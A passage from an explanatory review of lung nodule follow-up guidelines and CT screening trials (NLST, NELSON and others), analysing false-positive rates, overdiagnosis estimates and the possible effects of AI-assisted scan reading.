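For solid nodules, the British rule has the best support. A change in volume of less than 25% after a year means a doubling time of more than 1,130 days, well within the slow-growing group, for which NELSON recorded a two-year cancer risk of 0.8%. Some very slow cancers will also grow by less than 25% in a year, and a patient whose nodule was found by chance may never have another scan. Most of these cancers would take many years to become dangerous, so missing one matters more for a person of 50 than for one of 80. According to Radiopaedia's summary of the British guideline, if the volume has grown by more than 25% but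 the doubling time is over 600 days, the choice between discharge and further scans is largely the patient's.

Two years of diameter measurements provide weaker but still reasonable assurance for small solid nodules. The Fleischner Society also allows follow-up to end at 12 to 18 months if a nodule is "accurately measurable and unequivocally stable". This shorter option is harder to assess because, as Nair and colleagues point out, the guideline does not define that phrase. If it meant only that a 6 mm nodule had widened by less than 2 mm in a year, a cancer that doubled in volume every 300 days would qualify. The shorter period is easier to defend with volumetry or a much stricter reading of "stable".

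The choice of guideline can add a year of follow-up for the same nodule. The 129 mm³ nodule that Nair and colleagues describe changed in volume by only 3% over 12 months, so follow-up would end under the British guideline. Under the Fleischner guideline, the length of follow-up depends on the patient's estimated risk of cancer, which was 5.4% by one formula and 14.1% by another. The higher estimate would extend follow-up to 24 months, although the volume measurements provide little reason for the extra year.

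If subsolid nodules take a median of 71 months to grow, as the longest follow-up data suggest, the two guidelines' limits of four and five years are too short to detect much of that growth. Patel and Bade note that the American College of Chest Physicians recommends annual scans for at least three years, which is shorter still if doctors stop there. These patients' excellent survival is a better reason to stop scanning than the lack of growth. Four or five years is probably ample for an elderly patient with other serious illnesses. For someone in their fifties, an occasional scan after that seems sensible, although no trial has tested how often to scan.

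Under Lung-RADS version 1.1, which Byrne and Hammer criticised, any category 3 or 4 nodule that had not changed for three months moved to category 2, the group with a benign appearance or behaviour and a cancer risk below 1%. Lung-RADS 2022 relaxes follow-up much more slowly, lowering the category one step at a time. A 4A nodule that is stable at three months moves to category 3, is scanned again six months later, and returns to annual screening only if it is still stable.

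ESTI uses nearly the same steps. A solid nodule of 100 to 250 mm³ is scanned again at six months, and one of 250 to 500 mm³ at three and nine months, before annual screening resumes. By the calculations above, neither scheme can establish that a nodule is benign by then. ESTI instead aimed for intervals short enough that a cancer would rarely grow from under 1 cm to 2 cm before the next scan. To reach 2 cm, a 250 mm³ nodule would have to double in volume every 45 days for six months, and a 500 mm³ nodule every 30 days for three months.

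Both schemes therefore depend on people coming back. Gerard Silvestri, the pulmonologist who hosted the ReachMD discussion, said that the share of people who return for lung screening is quite low. Patel and Bade cite studies in which only 38% to 55% of patients with nodules received the care that guidelines recommend. A person who hears that a nodule is "stable" may reasonably conclude that it needs no more follow-up. Byrne and Hammer suggest that radiologists who move a nodule to category 2 mention in the report that it could still be a slow-growing cancer, so that the patient is not lost to follow-up.

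## Screening trials: false positives and overdiagnosis

Most people who are called back for extra scans under the guidelines do not have cancer, so following up small nodules is worthwhile only if screening prevents enough deaths. Most of the evidence on benefit and harm comes from two large randomised trials, NLST in the United States and NELSON in the Netherlands and Belgium.

### Lung cancer deaths

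NLST enrolled 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 between 2002 and 2004. All had smoked at least 30 pack-years and either still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. The researchers offered half of them three annual low-dose CT scans and the other half three annual chest X-rays. They chose X-rays over no screening because another trial was still testing whether X-ray screening saved lives. That trial found that it did not, so the X-ray group is a reasonable substitute for an unscreened one.

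By January 2009, 356 people in the CT group and 443 in the X-ray group had died of lung cancer, a 20% reduction with CT (95% confidence interval 7% to 27%). CT screening prevented about one lung cancer death for every 320 people screened.

The NELSON trial compared CT screening with no screening in 13,195 men and 2,594 women, nearly all aged 50 to 74 (De Koning, van der Aalst and colleagues, 2020, *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Volume CT Screening in a Randomized Trial*). Participants had smoked more than 15 cigarettes a day for over 25 years, or more than 10 a day for over 30 years. The screened group had scans at the start and after 1, 3 and 5.5 years.

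After ten years, 156 men in the screened group and 206 in the control group had died of lung cancer, a 24% reduction (6% to 39%). Screening prevented one death for about every 134 men offered it. This figure looks much better than NLST's partly because NELSON had more screening rounds and a longer follow-up. Among women the reduction was 33%, but the trial included too few women to rule out the possibility that screening had no effect.

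NLST's reduction in lung cancer deaths lasted, although it became smaller as a percentage. *Lung Cancer Incidence and Mortality with Extended Follow-up* (2019), by the trial's research team, reports a median follow-up of 12.3 years. By then, 1,147 people in the CT group and 1,236 in the X-ray group had died of lung cancer, a reduction of 8%. The CT group still had 3.3 fewer deaths per 1,000 people, almost the same as before. The percentage fell because screening had stopped after three rounds, and cancers that developed later added nearly 700 deaths to each group.

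The same dilution affects pooled results. *Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose CT in Smokers*, a meta-analysis of eight trials, found 20% fewer lung cancer deaths in the trials that compared CT with no screening, but 12% fewer once it included NLST's long-term data.

Evidence that screening reduces deaths from all causes is weaker. In NLST, these deaths were at first 6.7% lower with screening, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after 12 years. In NELSON, 868 screened men and 860 unscreened men died. Lung cancer caused about a fifth of those deaths, so a trial of that size could not reliably detect how preventing a quarter of the lung cancer deaths would change the total.

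### False-positive results in NLST

In NLST, a scan was positive if it showed any uncalcified nodule at least 4 mm wide in any direction. Lung-RADS now uses 6 mm for solid nodules on a first scan. NLST's lower threshold largely explains why 24% of scans were positive and 96% of those results were false. Because people had up to three scans, 39% of the CT group had at least one positive result. The false-positive count excludes another 7.5% of scans that showed other abnormalities that might need attention, such as heart or kidney problems.

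For most people, a false-positive result meant more imaging. The next table shows how often it led to something worse. Its figures are calculated from the trial's counts, which are per positive scan, so a few people may be counted twice.

| Over three rounds of CT | Per 1,000 people in the CT group |
|---|---|
| At least one positive scan | 391 |
| Invasive procedure in someone without lung cancer | About 17 |
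| Surgery in someone without lung cancer | About 6 |
| Major complication of such a procedure | 0.4 |
| Death within 60 days of such a procedure | 0.2 |
| Lung cancer deaths prevented | About 3 |

The 0.2 represents six people, and nobody knows whether the procedures caused their deaths. Screening therefore prevented deaths much more often than it caused serious physical harm to people without cancer, but it led to unnecessary surgery about twice as often as it prevented a death. Roughly a quarter of the people who had surgery after a positive scan (164 of 673) turned out not to have lung cancer. In the first round alone, 90 of nearly 7,000 people with false-positive results had surgical procedures, according to NEJM Clinician.

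The harm could be greater in ordinary hospitals. Many NLST centres were known for their expertise, and about 1% of patients who had lung cancer surgery in the trial died afterwards, compared with 4% in earlier figures for the United States. But the harm could also be smaller now, because NLST set no fixed plan for investigating nodules, and under current guidelines many of the same people would have a repeat scan instead of a biopsy.

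Worry is harder to measure. Fernández‐Sáenz, de la Torre‐Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Screening for lung cancer*, pooled anxiety scores from NELSON and the Danish and UK trials and found practically no difference between people offered CT and people who were not. This average can hide anxiety among people who waited three months for a repeat scan, because more people got a clear result straight away.

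### NELSON's indeterminate scans

NELSON used software to measure nodules and sorted scans into three classes. A solid nodule under 50 mm³ (about 4.6 mm wide) counted as negative and one over 500 mm³ (9.8 mm) as positive. Those in between were "indeterminate", and the person had another scan three to four months later. If the nodule's volume doubling time was under 400 days, the result became positive; otherwise, negative.

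De Koning and colleagues compare the 2.1% of scans called positive in NELSON with 24% in NLST. NELSON's figure excludes the 9.2% of scans that were indeterminate, most of which would have been positive from the start in NLST. For this reason, *What is the balance of benefits and harms for lung cancer screening* calls NELSON's false-positive rate "nominally" lower.

A fairer comparison counts every scan that led to further tests or scans in someone without lung cancer. The last two rows of this table show that comparison, using counts from both trials.

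| | NLST | NELSON (men) |
|---|---|---|
| Scans called positive | 24.2% | 2.1% |
| Share of positive scans that led to a cancer diagnosis | 3.6% | 43.5% |
| Published false-positive rate, as a share of all scans | 23.3% | 1.2% |
| Scans that led to an extra test or scan in someone without cancer | About 17% | 8–10% |
| The same, first round only | About 24% | 19–21% |

NELSON's results are given as ranges because de Koning and colleagues do not report how many of the 467 positive scans were initially indeterminate. The 17% for NLST is lower than the trial's published rate because more than a quarter of its positive scans had no recorded follow-up.

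The published rates differ almost twentyfold, but on this count the gap is only about twofold, and in the first round it nearly disappears. NELSON's advantage came mainly in later rounds. Only 5.9% of its second-round scans were indeterminate, because a known nodule that had not grown no longer needed extra attention. In NLST, an unchanged nodule still counted as positive in the second year, when 27.9% of scans were positive. Radiologists there could dismiss stable nodules only in the third round, when the rate fell to 16.8%.

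The consequences for patients also differed. An indeterminate result in NELSON led to one more low-dose scan, while a positive first scan in NLST led to a PET scan in 10% of cases, bronchoscopy in 4% and surgery in 4%. But many of the NLST patients who had these procedures did have cancer, and NELSON's main results do not include the number of biopsies or operations on people without cancer, only that the trial recorded no adverse events from screening. NELSON's approach probably caused fewer unnecessary procedures, but the published figures do not show how many fewer.

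### Raising the size threshold

Researchers can also apply a stricter rule to stored trial results and count what would have changed. Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues (2015) did this with the first version of Lung-RADS in *Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial*.

| | Original NLST rule | Lung-RADS |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, first scan | 26.6% | 12.8% |
| False-positive rate, later scans | 21.8% | 5.3% |
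| Sensitivity for cancer, first scan | 93.5% | 84.9% |
| Sensitivity for cancer, later scans | 93.8% | 78.6% |

These percentages, applied to the trial's totals, mean about 11,600 fewer false-positive results over three rounds and about 85 more cancers on scans called negative. Roughly 135 false positives would be avoided for each additional cancer on a scan called negative. Most of the 85 people would have had another scan a year later, so their diagnoses would have been delayed rather than missed entirely. The re-analysis cannot show how many of these cancers would have become incurable in that year, because doctors in the trial had already acted on them.

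Sensitivity fell more on later scans, probably because that version of Lung-RADS relaxed follow-up after only three months without growth. Lung-RADS 2022 is more cautious, so it should miss fewer cancers.

Size alone had a smaller cost in I-ELCAP, the international screening programme. In *Definition of a positive test result in computed tomography screening for lung cancer* (2013), Henschke, Yip and colleagues looked at the first scans of 21,136 people. The programme's own threshold was 5 mm for solid and part-solid nodules, and they calculated the effect of raising it:

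| Threshold | Positive first scans | Reduction in follow-up tests | Cancers diagnosed up to 9 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 16% | – | – |
| 6 mm | 10.2% | 36% | 0% |
| 7 mm | 7.1% | 56% | 5.0% |
| 8 mm | 5.1% | 68% | 5.9% |
| 9 mm | 4.0% | 75% | 6.7% |

Raising the threshold for a positive scan from 5 to 6 mm avoided more than a third of follow-up tests without delaying any diagnoses. Raising it to 7 mm avoided about 650 more positive scans but delayed about six cancer diagnoses, or one for every 110 positive scans avoided. This is good evidence for a threshold near 6 mm on a first scan. The evidence against a higher threshold is weaker, because the delays of up to nine months may have made little difference to the patients, and the study did not measure this effect.

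The two re-analyses' apparent disagreement about the 6 mm threshold for solid nodules may come from other differences between them. Lung-RADS uses that threshold and still lost sensitivity on first scans, but NLST started from 4 mm instead of 5 mm, and Lung-RADS also raised the limit for pure ground-glass nodules to 20 mm. Some of the cancers Lung-RADS classed as negative were therefore probably slow-growing ground-glass tumours, for which a delay matters least.

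### Estimating overdiagnosis from extra cancers

A repeat scan or biopsy resolves a false positive by showing that the person does not have cancer. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real cancer that would have stayed harmless. Pathologists can confirm the cancer, and the person usually has part of a lung removed for it. Because doctors treat almost everyone they diagnose, nobody can observe which tumours would have been harmless if left alone.

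Trials estimate overdiagnosis by comparing a screened group with a control group. Randomisation makes two large groups about equally likely to develop lung cancer. Screening finds some cancers years before they would have caused symptoms, so the screened group has more diagnoses at first. Once screening stops, the control group should catch up as its cancers begin to cause symptoms. Any excess that never disappears is overdiagnosis.

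Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 people, and each group has 50 cancers a year that would eventually cause symptoms. One group is screened for three years. Screening finds 200 cancers, 10 of which would never have caused symptoms.

| Years since the start | Cancers, screened group | Cancers, unscreened group | Surplus | Surplus as a share of the 200 found by screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
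| 3 | 250 | 150 | 100 | 50% |
| 7 | 385 | 350 | 35 | 17.5% |
| 12 | 612 | 600 | 12 | 6% |
| Eventually | | | 10 | 5% |

The true rate of overdiagnosis is 5% throughout, but a researcher who stopped counting after three years would report 50%, because 90 of the 100 surplus cancers have counterparts in the unscreened group that have not yet been diagnosed. The estimate falls with longer follow-up as those cancers are diagnosed.

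The control group's cancer count can take a long time to catch up with the screened group's. *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program* gives 10 to 15 years, and de Koning and colleagues cite models in which CT finds some cancers 9 to 12 years early. But if people in the control group start having CT scans during a longer follow-up, they too will have overdiagnosed cancers, and the difference between the groups will understate how much overdiagnosis screening causes.

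### How the estimates compare

In NLST, the estimated rate of overdiagnosis fell with longer follow-up. Patz, Pinsky and colleagues (2014), in *Overdiagnosis in low-dose computed tomography screening for lung cancer*, counted 1,089 cancers in the CT group and 969 in the X-ray group, a surplus of 120. Screening had detected 649 of the cancers in the CT group, according to MDedge, so the estimate was 120 out of 649, or 18.5%. After about five more years of follow-up, the surplus fell to 20 and the estimate to 3.1%.

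The percentage also depends on what the surplus is divided by. A patient whose cancer was just found by screening wants to know the share of such cancers that are overdiagnosed. Someone deciding whether to be screened needs the number of overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 people. The table gives both, along with the share of all cancers in the screened group, which some reviews use.

| Estimate | Years since last screening round | Surplus cancers | Share of screen-detected cancers | Share of all cancers in the group | Per 1,000 people offered screening |
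|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLST, 2014 | 4.5 | 120 | 18.5% | 11.0% | 4.5 |
| NLST, extended | 9.3 | 20 | 3.1% | 1.2% | 0.7 |
| NELSON men, year 10 | 4.5 | 40 | 19.7% | 11.6% | 6.1 |
| NELSON men, year 11 | 5.5 | 18 | 8.9% | Not reported | 2.7 |

The two trials' overdiagnosis estimates agree closely at 4.5 years after the last screening round. NELSON's estimate fell by more than half over the next year, to 8.9%, which de Koning and colleagues treat as an upper limit. It is reasonable to expect the estimate to keep falling, but the confidence interval runs from −18% to 32%, so the data do not rule out overdiagnosis above 8.9%.

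The 3.1% from NLST is just as uncertain. A difference of 20 cases between two totals of about 1,700 could easily arise by chance, and a rough calculation gives a range from below zero to about 20%. That difference combines 75 more cases of bronchioloalveolar carcinoma in the CT group with 55 fewer cases of all other lung cancers. Bronchioloalveolar carcinoma is an old name for a group of mostly slow-growing adenocarcinomas that often appear as subsolid nodules. CT screening cannot prevent cancer, so the shortfall of 55 is probably due mostly to chance. Without that shortfall, the excess would be 75 out of 649, or about 12%. Some tumours of the kind labelled bronchioloalveolar in the CT group may have been diagnosed years later in the X-ray group under another name, which would lower the figure. The true rate in NLST could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

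CT scans in the X-ray group after the trial's screening ended probably did not distort the result much. Doctors seldom find bronchioloalveolar carcinoma without CT, and only about four people a year in each group were diagnosed with it in that period.

The Danish trial is the outlier, with an estimate of 67% overdiagnosis five years after its last screening round. The Italian ITALUNG trial found no overdiagnosis after almost as long a follow-up. Each trial had only about 1,600 to 2,050 people per group, so chance could change either estimate substantially. Bruno Heleno, first author of the Danish analysis, told AuntMinnie that the high rate did not necessarily mean the harm outweighed the benefit (*Lung cancer overdiagnosis varies widely on CT screening*).

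Pooling the trials has not settled how common overdiagnosis is. Brodersen, Voss and colleagues estimated it at 38% in 2020, using trials with three to five years of follow-up. Fernández‐Sáenz and colleagues included only trials with at least six years of follow-up after screening and estimated it at 7%, with a confidence interval from −10% to 24%. They rated the certainty of this result as low.

Their six-year rule is sensible, but it left only three small trials with about 11,000 participants and excluded NELSON, which missed the cut-off by six months. They describe their percentage as the chance that a screen-detected cancer is overdiagnosed, but their 1% for NLST matches 20 out of all 1,701 cancers, not 20 out of the 649 found by screening. If they also divided by all cancers in the other trials, the overdiagnosed share of screen-detected cancers would be higher than 7%.

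Their estimate of the cost, about €2 million per 100,000 people screened, is less useful because they multiplied 300 overdiagnosed people by the average extra cost of screening per participant, not by the cost of treating a cancer that did not need treatment. Their estimate of deaths after surgery for overdiagnosed cancer, between 4 and 13 per 100,000 people screened, is a better indication of the harm. For comparison, the long-term NLST result corresponds to about 330 lung cancer deaths prevented per 100,000.

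### Deaths from other causes

A cancer can be harmless because it hardly grows, or because the patient dies of something else first. *Overdiagnosis in lung cancer screening* objects to defining overdiagnosis by cause of death, because that definition can include aggressive cancers that were treated successfully. This objection is fair when labelling individual patients, but it matters less for the trials, which count excess cancers without identifying which patients were overdiagnosed. And if a 78-year-old man with severe heart failure has a cancer that would have killed him at 85, an operation may only harm him, however aggressive the cancer looks under a microscope.

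*Population impact of lung cancer screening in the United States* used a simulation to estimate overdiagnosis due to other causes of death. It counted a cancer as overdiagnosed if screening led to the diagnosis and the person then died of something else. By this definition, 3.6% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed, and 73% of the overdiagnosed cancers were in people aged 70 to 79. A programme could therefore avoid much of this harm by not screening older people who are too ill to benefit.

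The number of overdiagnosed cancers per 100 deaths prevented also varies by source. The model projected about 15. Patz and colleagues found 138 in NLST, but the trial's extended follow-up gives about 22 (20 surplus cancers against 89 fewer deaths). In NELSON, the figure was 80 at ten years. Based on the longest follow-up available, screening heavy smokers prevents several deaths for each person it overdiagnoses.

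### Women in Taiwan

These trials all recruited people at high risk, nearly always because they smoked. Few women in Taiwan smoke, but hospitals and others there have promoted CT screening to the general public since the early 2000s. In *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis Among Asian Women*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2022) used the national cancer registry to study the effect of this promotion.

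| Lung cancer among women in Taiwan | 2004 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage diagnoses per 100,000 | 2.3 | 14.4 |
| Late-stage diagnoses per 100,000 | 18.7 | 19.3 |

Early-stage diagnoses rose, but late-stage diagnoses did not fall, as they should have if screening were catching cancers that would otherwise have become advanced. The death rate from lung cancer also stayed about the same. Gao and colleagues conclude that almost all the additional early cancers were overdiagnosed. Five-year survival rose from 18% to 40% between 2004 and 2013, but this need not mean treatment improved, because adding thousands of people with harmless tumours to the patient list raises the survival rate without preventing any deaths.

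A registry study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and Gao and colleagues did not know which women had been screened. If something else was making lung cancer more common, a flat late-stage rate could hide a real benefit. Some of the early cancers may also grow so slowly that they would have become advanced only after 2018. These effects would have to be large to explain a sixfold rise in early cancers with no visible fall in late ones, so the study is still a serious warning about screening people at low risk.

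Screening non-smokers can produce much more overdiagnosis per death prevented than screening heavy smokers, because non-smokers have fewer of the aggressive cancers that screening can usefully catch, such as squamous-cell tumours, and more of the slow-growing adenocarcinomas that appear as ground-glass nodules. A high rate of overdiagnosis in non-smokers therefore does not contradict the results of NLST or NELSON, which enrolled heavy smokers.

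### Removing or watching subsolid nodules

In both populations, much of the suspected overdiagnosis involves types of tumour that usually appear as subsolid nodules. In NLST, the overdiagnosis estimate for bronchioloalveolar carcinoma was 79% in 2014 and did not change after the extended follow-up, while the estimate for all lung cancers fell by more than four-fifths. A model fitted to the trial's data had predicted that only about 25% of screen-detected bronchioloalveolar carcinomas would cause symptoms within ten years, compared with 94% of other screen-detected lung cancers.

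Prokop and colleagues conclude that doctors should judge a nodule by how aggressive it appears and not only by whether it is cancer. They define overtreatment as treating a cancer without affecting the patient's survival, and consider it most likely in slow-growing tumours and in patients with other serious illnesses. Under the ESTI recommendation, growth of the solid part is therefore the main reason to act on a subsolid nodule, and a nodule that remains pure ground-glass can usually stay under observation.

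Doctors who favour early removal can point out that slow-growing tumours can still do harm. Of the 110 bronchioloalveolar carcinomas that NLST first recorded in its CT group, 16 were already at stage IIIB or IV. In the model, 25% of such tumours would cause symptoms within ten years and others would do so later, so a healthy 55-year-old has time to be harmed by a tumour that would never trouble someone of 80. Some specialists doubt that overdiagnosis is common. *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program* cites a review by Frederic Grannis that found little evidence for substantial numbers of overdiagnosed cases.

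NELSON provides some support for watching persistent subsolid nodules. Its doctors were "highly restrictive" about biopsying and treating them, according to de Koning and colleagues, yet the trial reduced lung cancer deaths by at least as much as NLST. This evidence is indirect because NELSON did not randomise patients to surgery or observation, but it agrees with the excellent survival of patients whose doctors chose to watch. The advanced cases in NLST are a reason to keep scanning subsolid nodules and to act when a solid part appears or grows.

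### More sensitive reading

Radiologists read the NLST scans between 2002 and 2007 without modern AI. In NELSON, radiologists used software to measure nodules, but not the deep-learning programs that now find them. Neither trial assigned people to more or less sensitive reading, so neither can show whether finding more nodules saves more lives.

The trials give an idea of how many more cancers better scan reading could have caught. In NLST's CT group, 649 people had a cancer diagnosis after a positive scan and only 44 after a negative one, about 1.6 per 1,000 people. Some of those 44 cancers were probably visible on the scan, and a better reader might have caught them. But 15 were small-cell cancers, which can grow from invisible to advanced between two yearly scans. In NELSON, with gaps of up to 2.5 years between scans, 44 of the 344 cancers in screened men appeared between rounds.

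More sensitive reading could also have found some of the 379 cancers from NLST's second and third rounds earlier. Schroeder's reader study showed that a few of these were visible, in hindsight, a year or more before they were detected. The number of lives saved would depend on how many of them became incurable in the meantime, and many were still at an early stage when the trial detected them.

NLST's 4 mm threshold was very sensitive, and the re-analyses suggest that the last cancers it gained each came with more than 100 false positives. AI that marks more nodules of 4 to 6 mm would have a similar effect if radiologists acted on every mark. In the Seoul trial, radiologists using AI did advise follow-up scans for about twice as many people. A 6 mm threshold on first scans would avoid most of these false positives.

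AI's effect on overdiagnosis is harder to predict because it depends on which kinds of extra nodules AI finds. Finding more solid nodules should add little overdiagnosis, since most solid cancers grow fast enough to cause symptoms eventually. But overdiagnosis could rise considerably if AI finds more ground-glass nodules and surgeons remove them, especially at check-up clinics like the one in Seoul, whose clients may resemble the women in the Taiwanese registry more than the heavy smokers in NLST.
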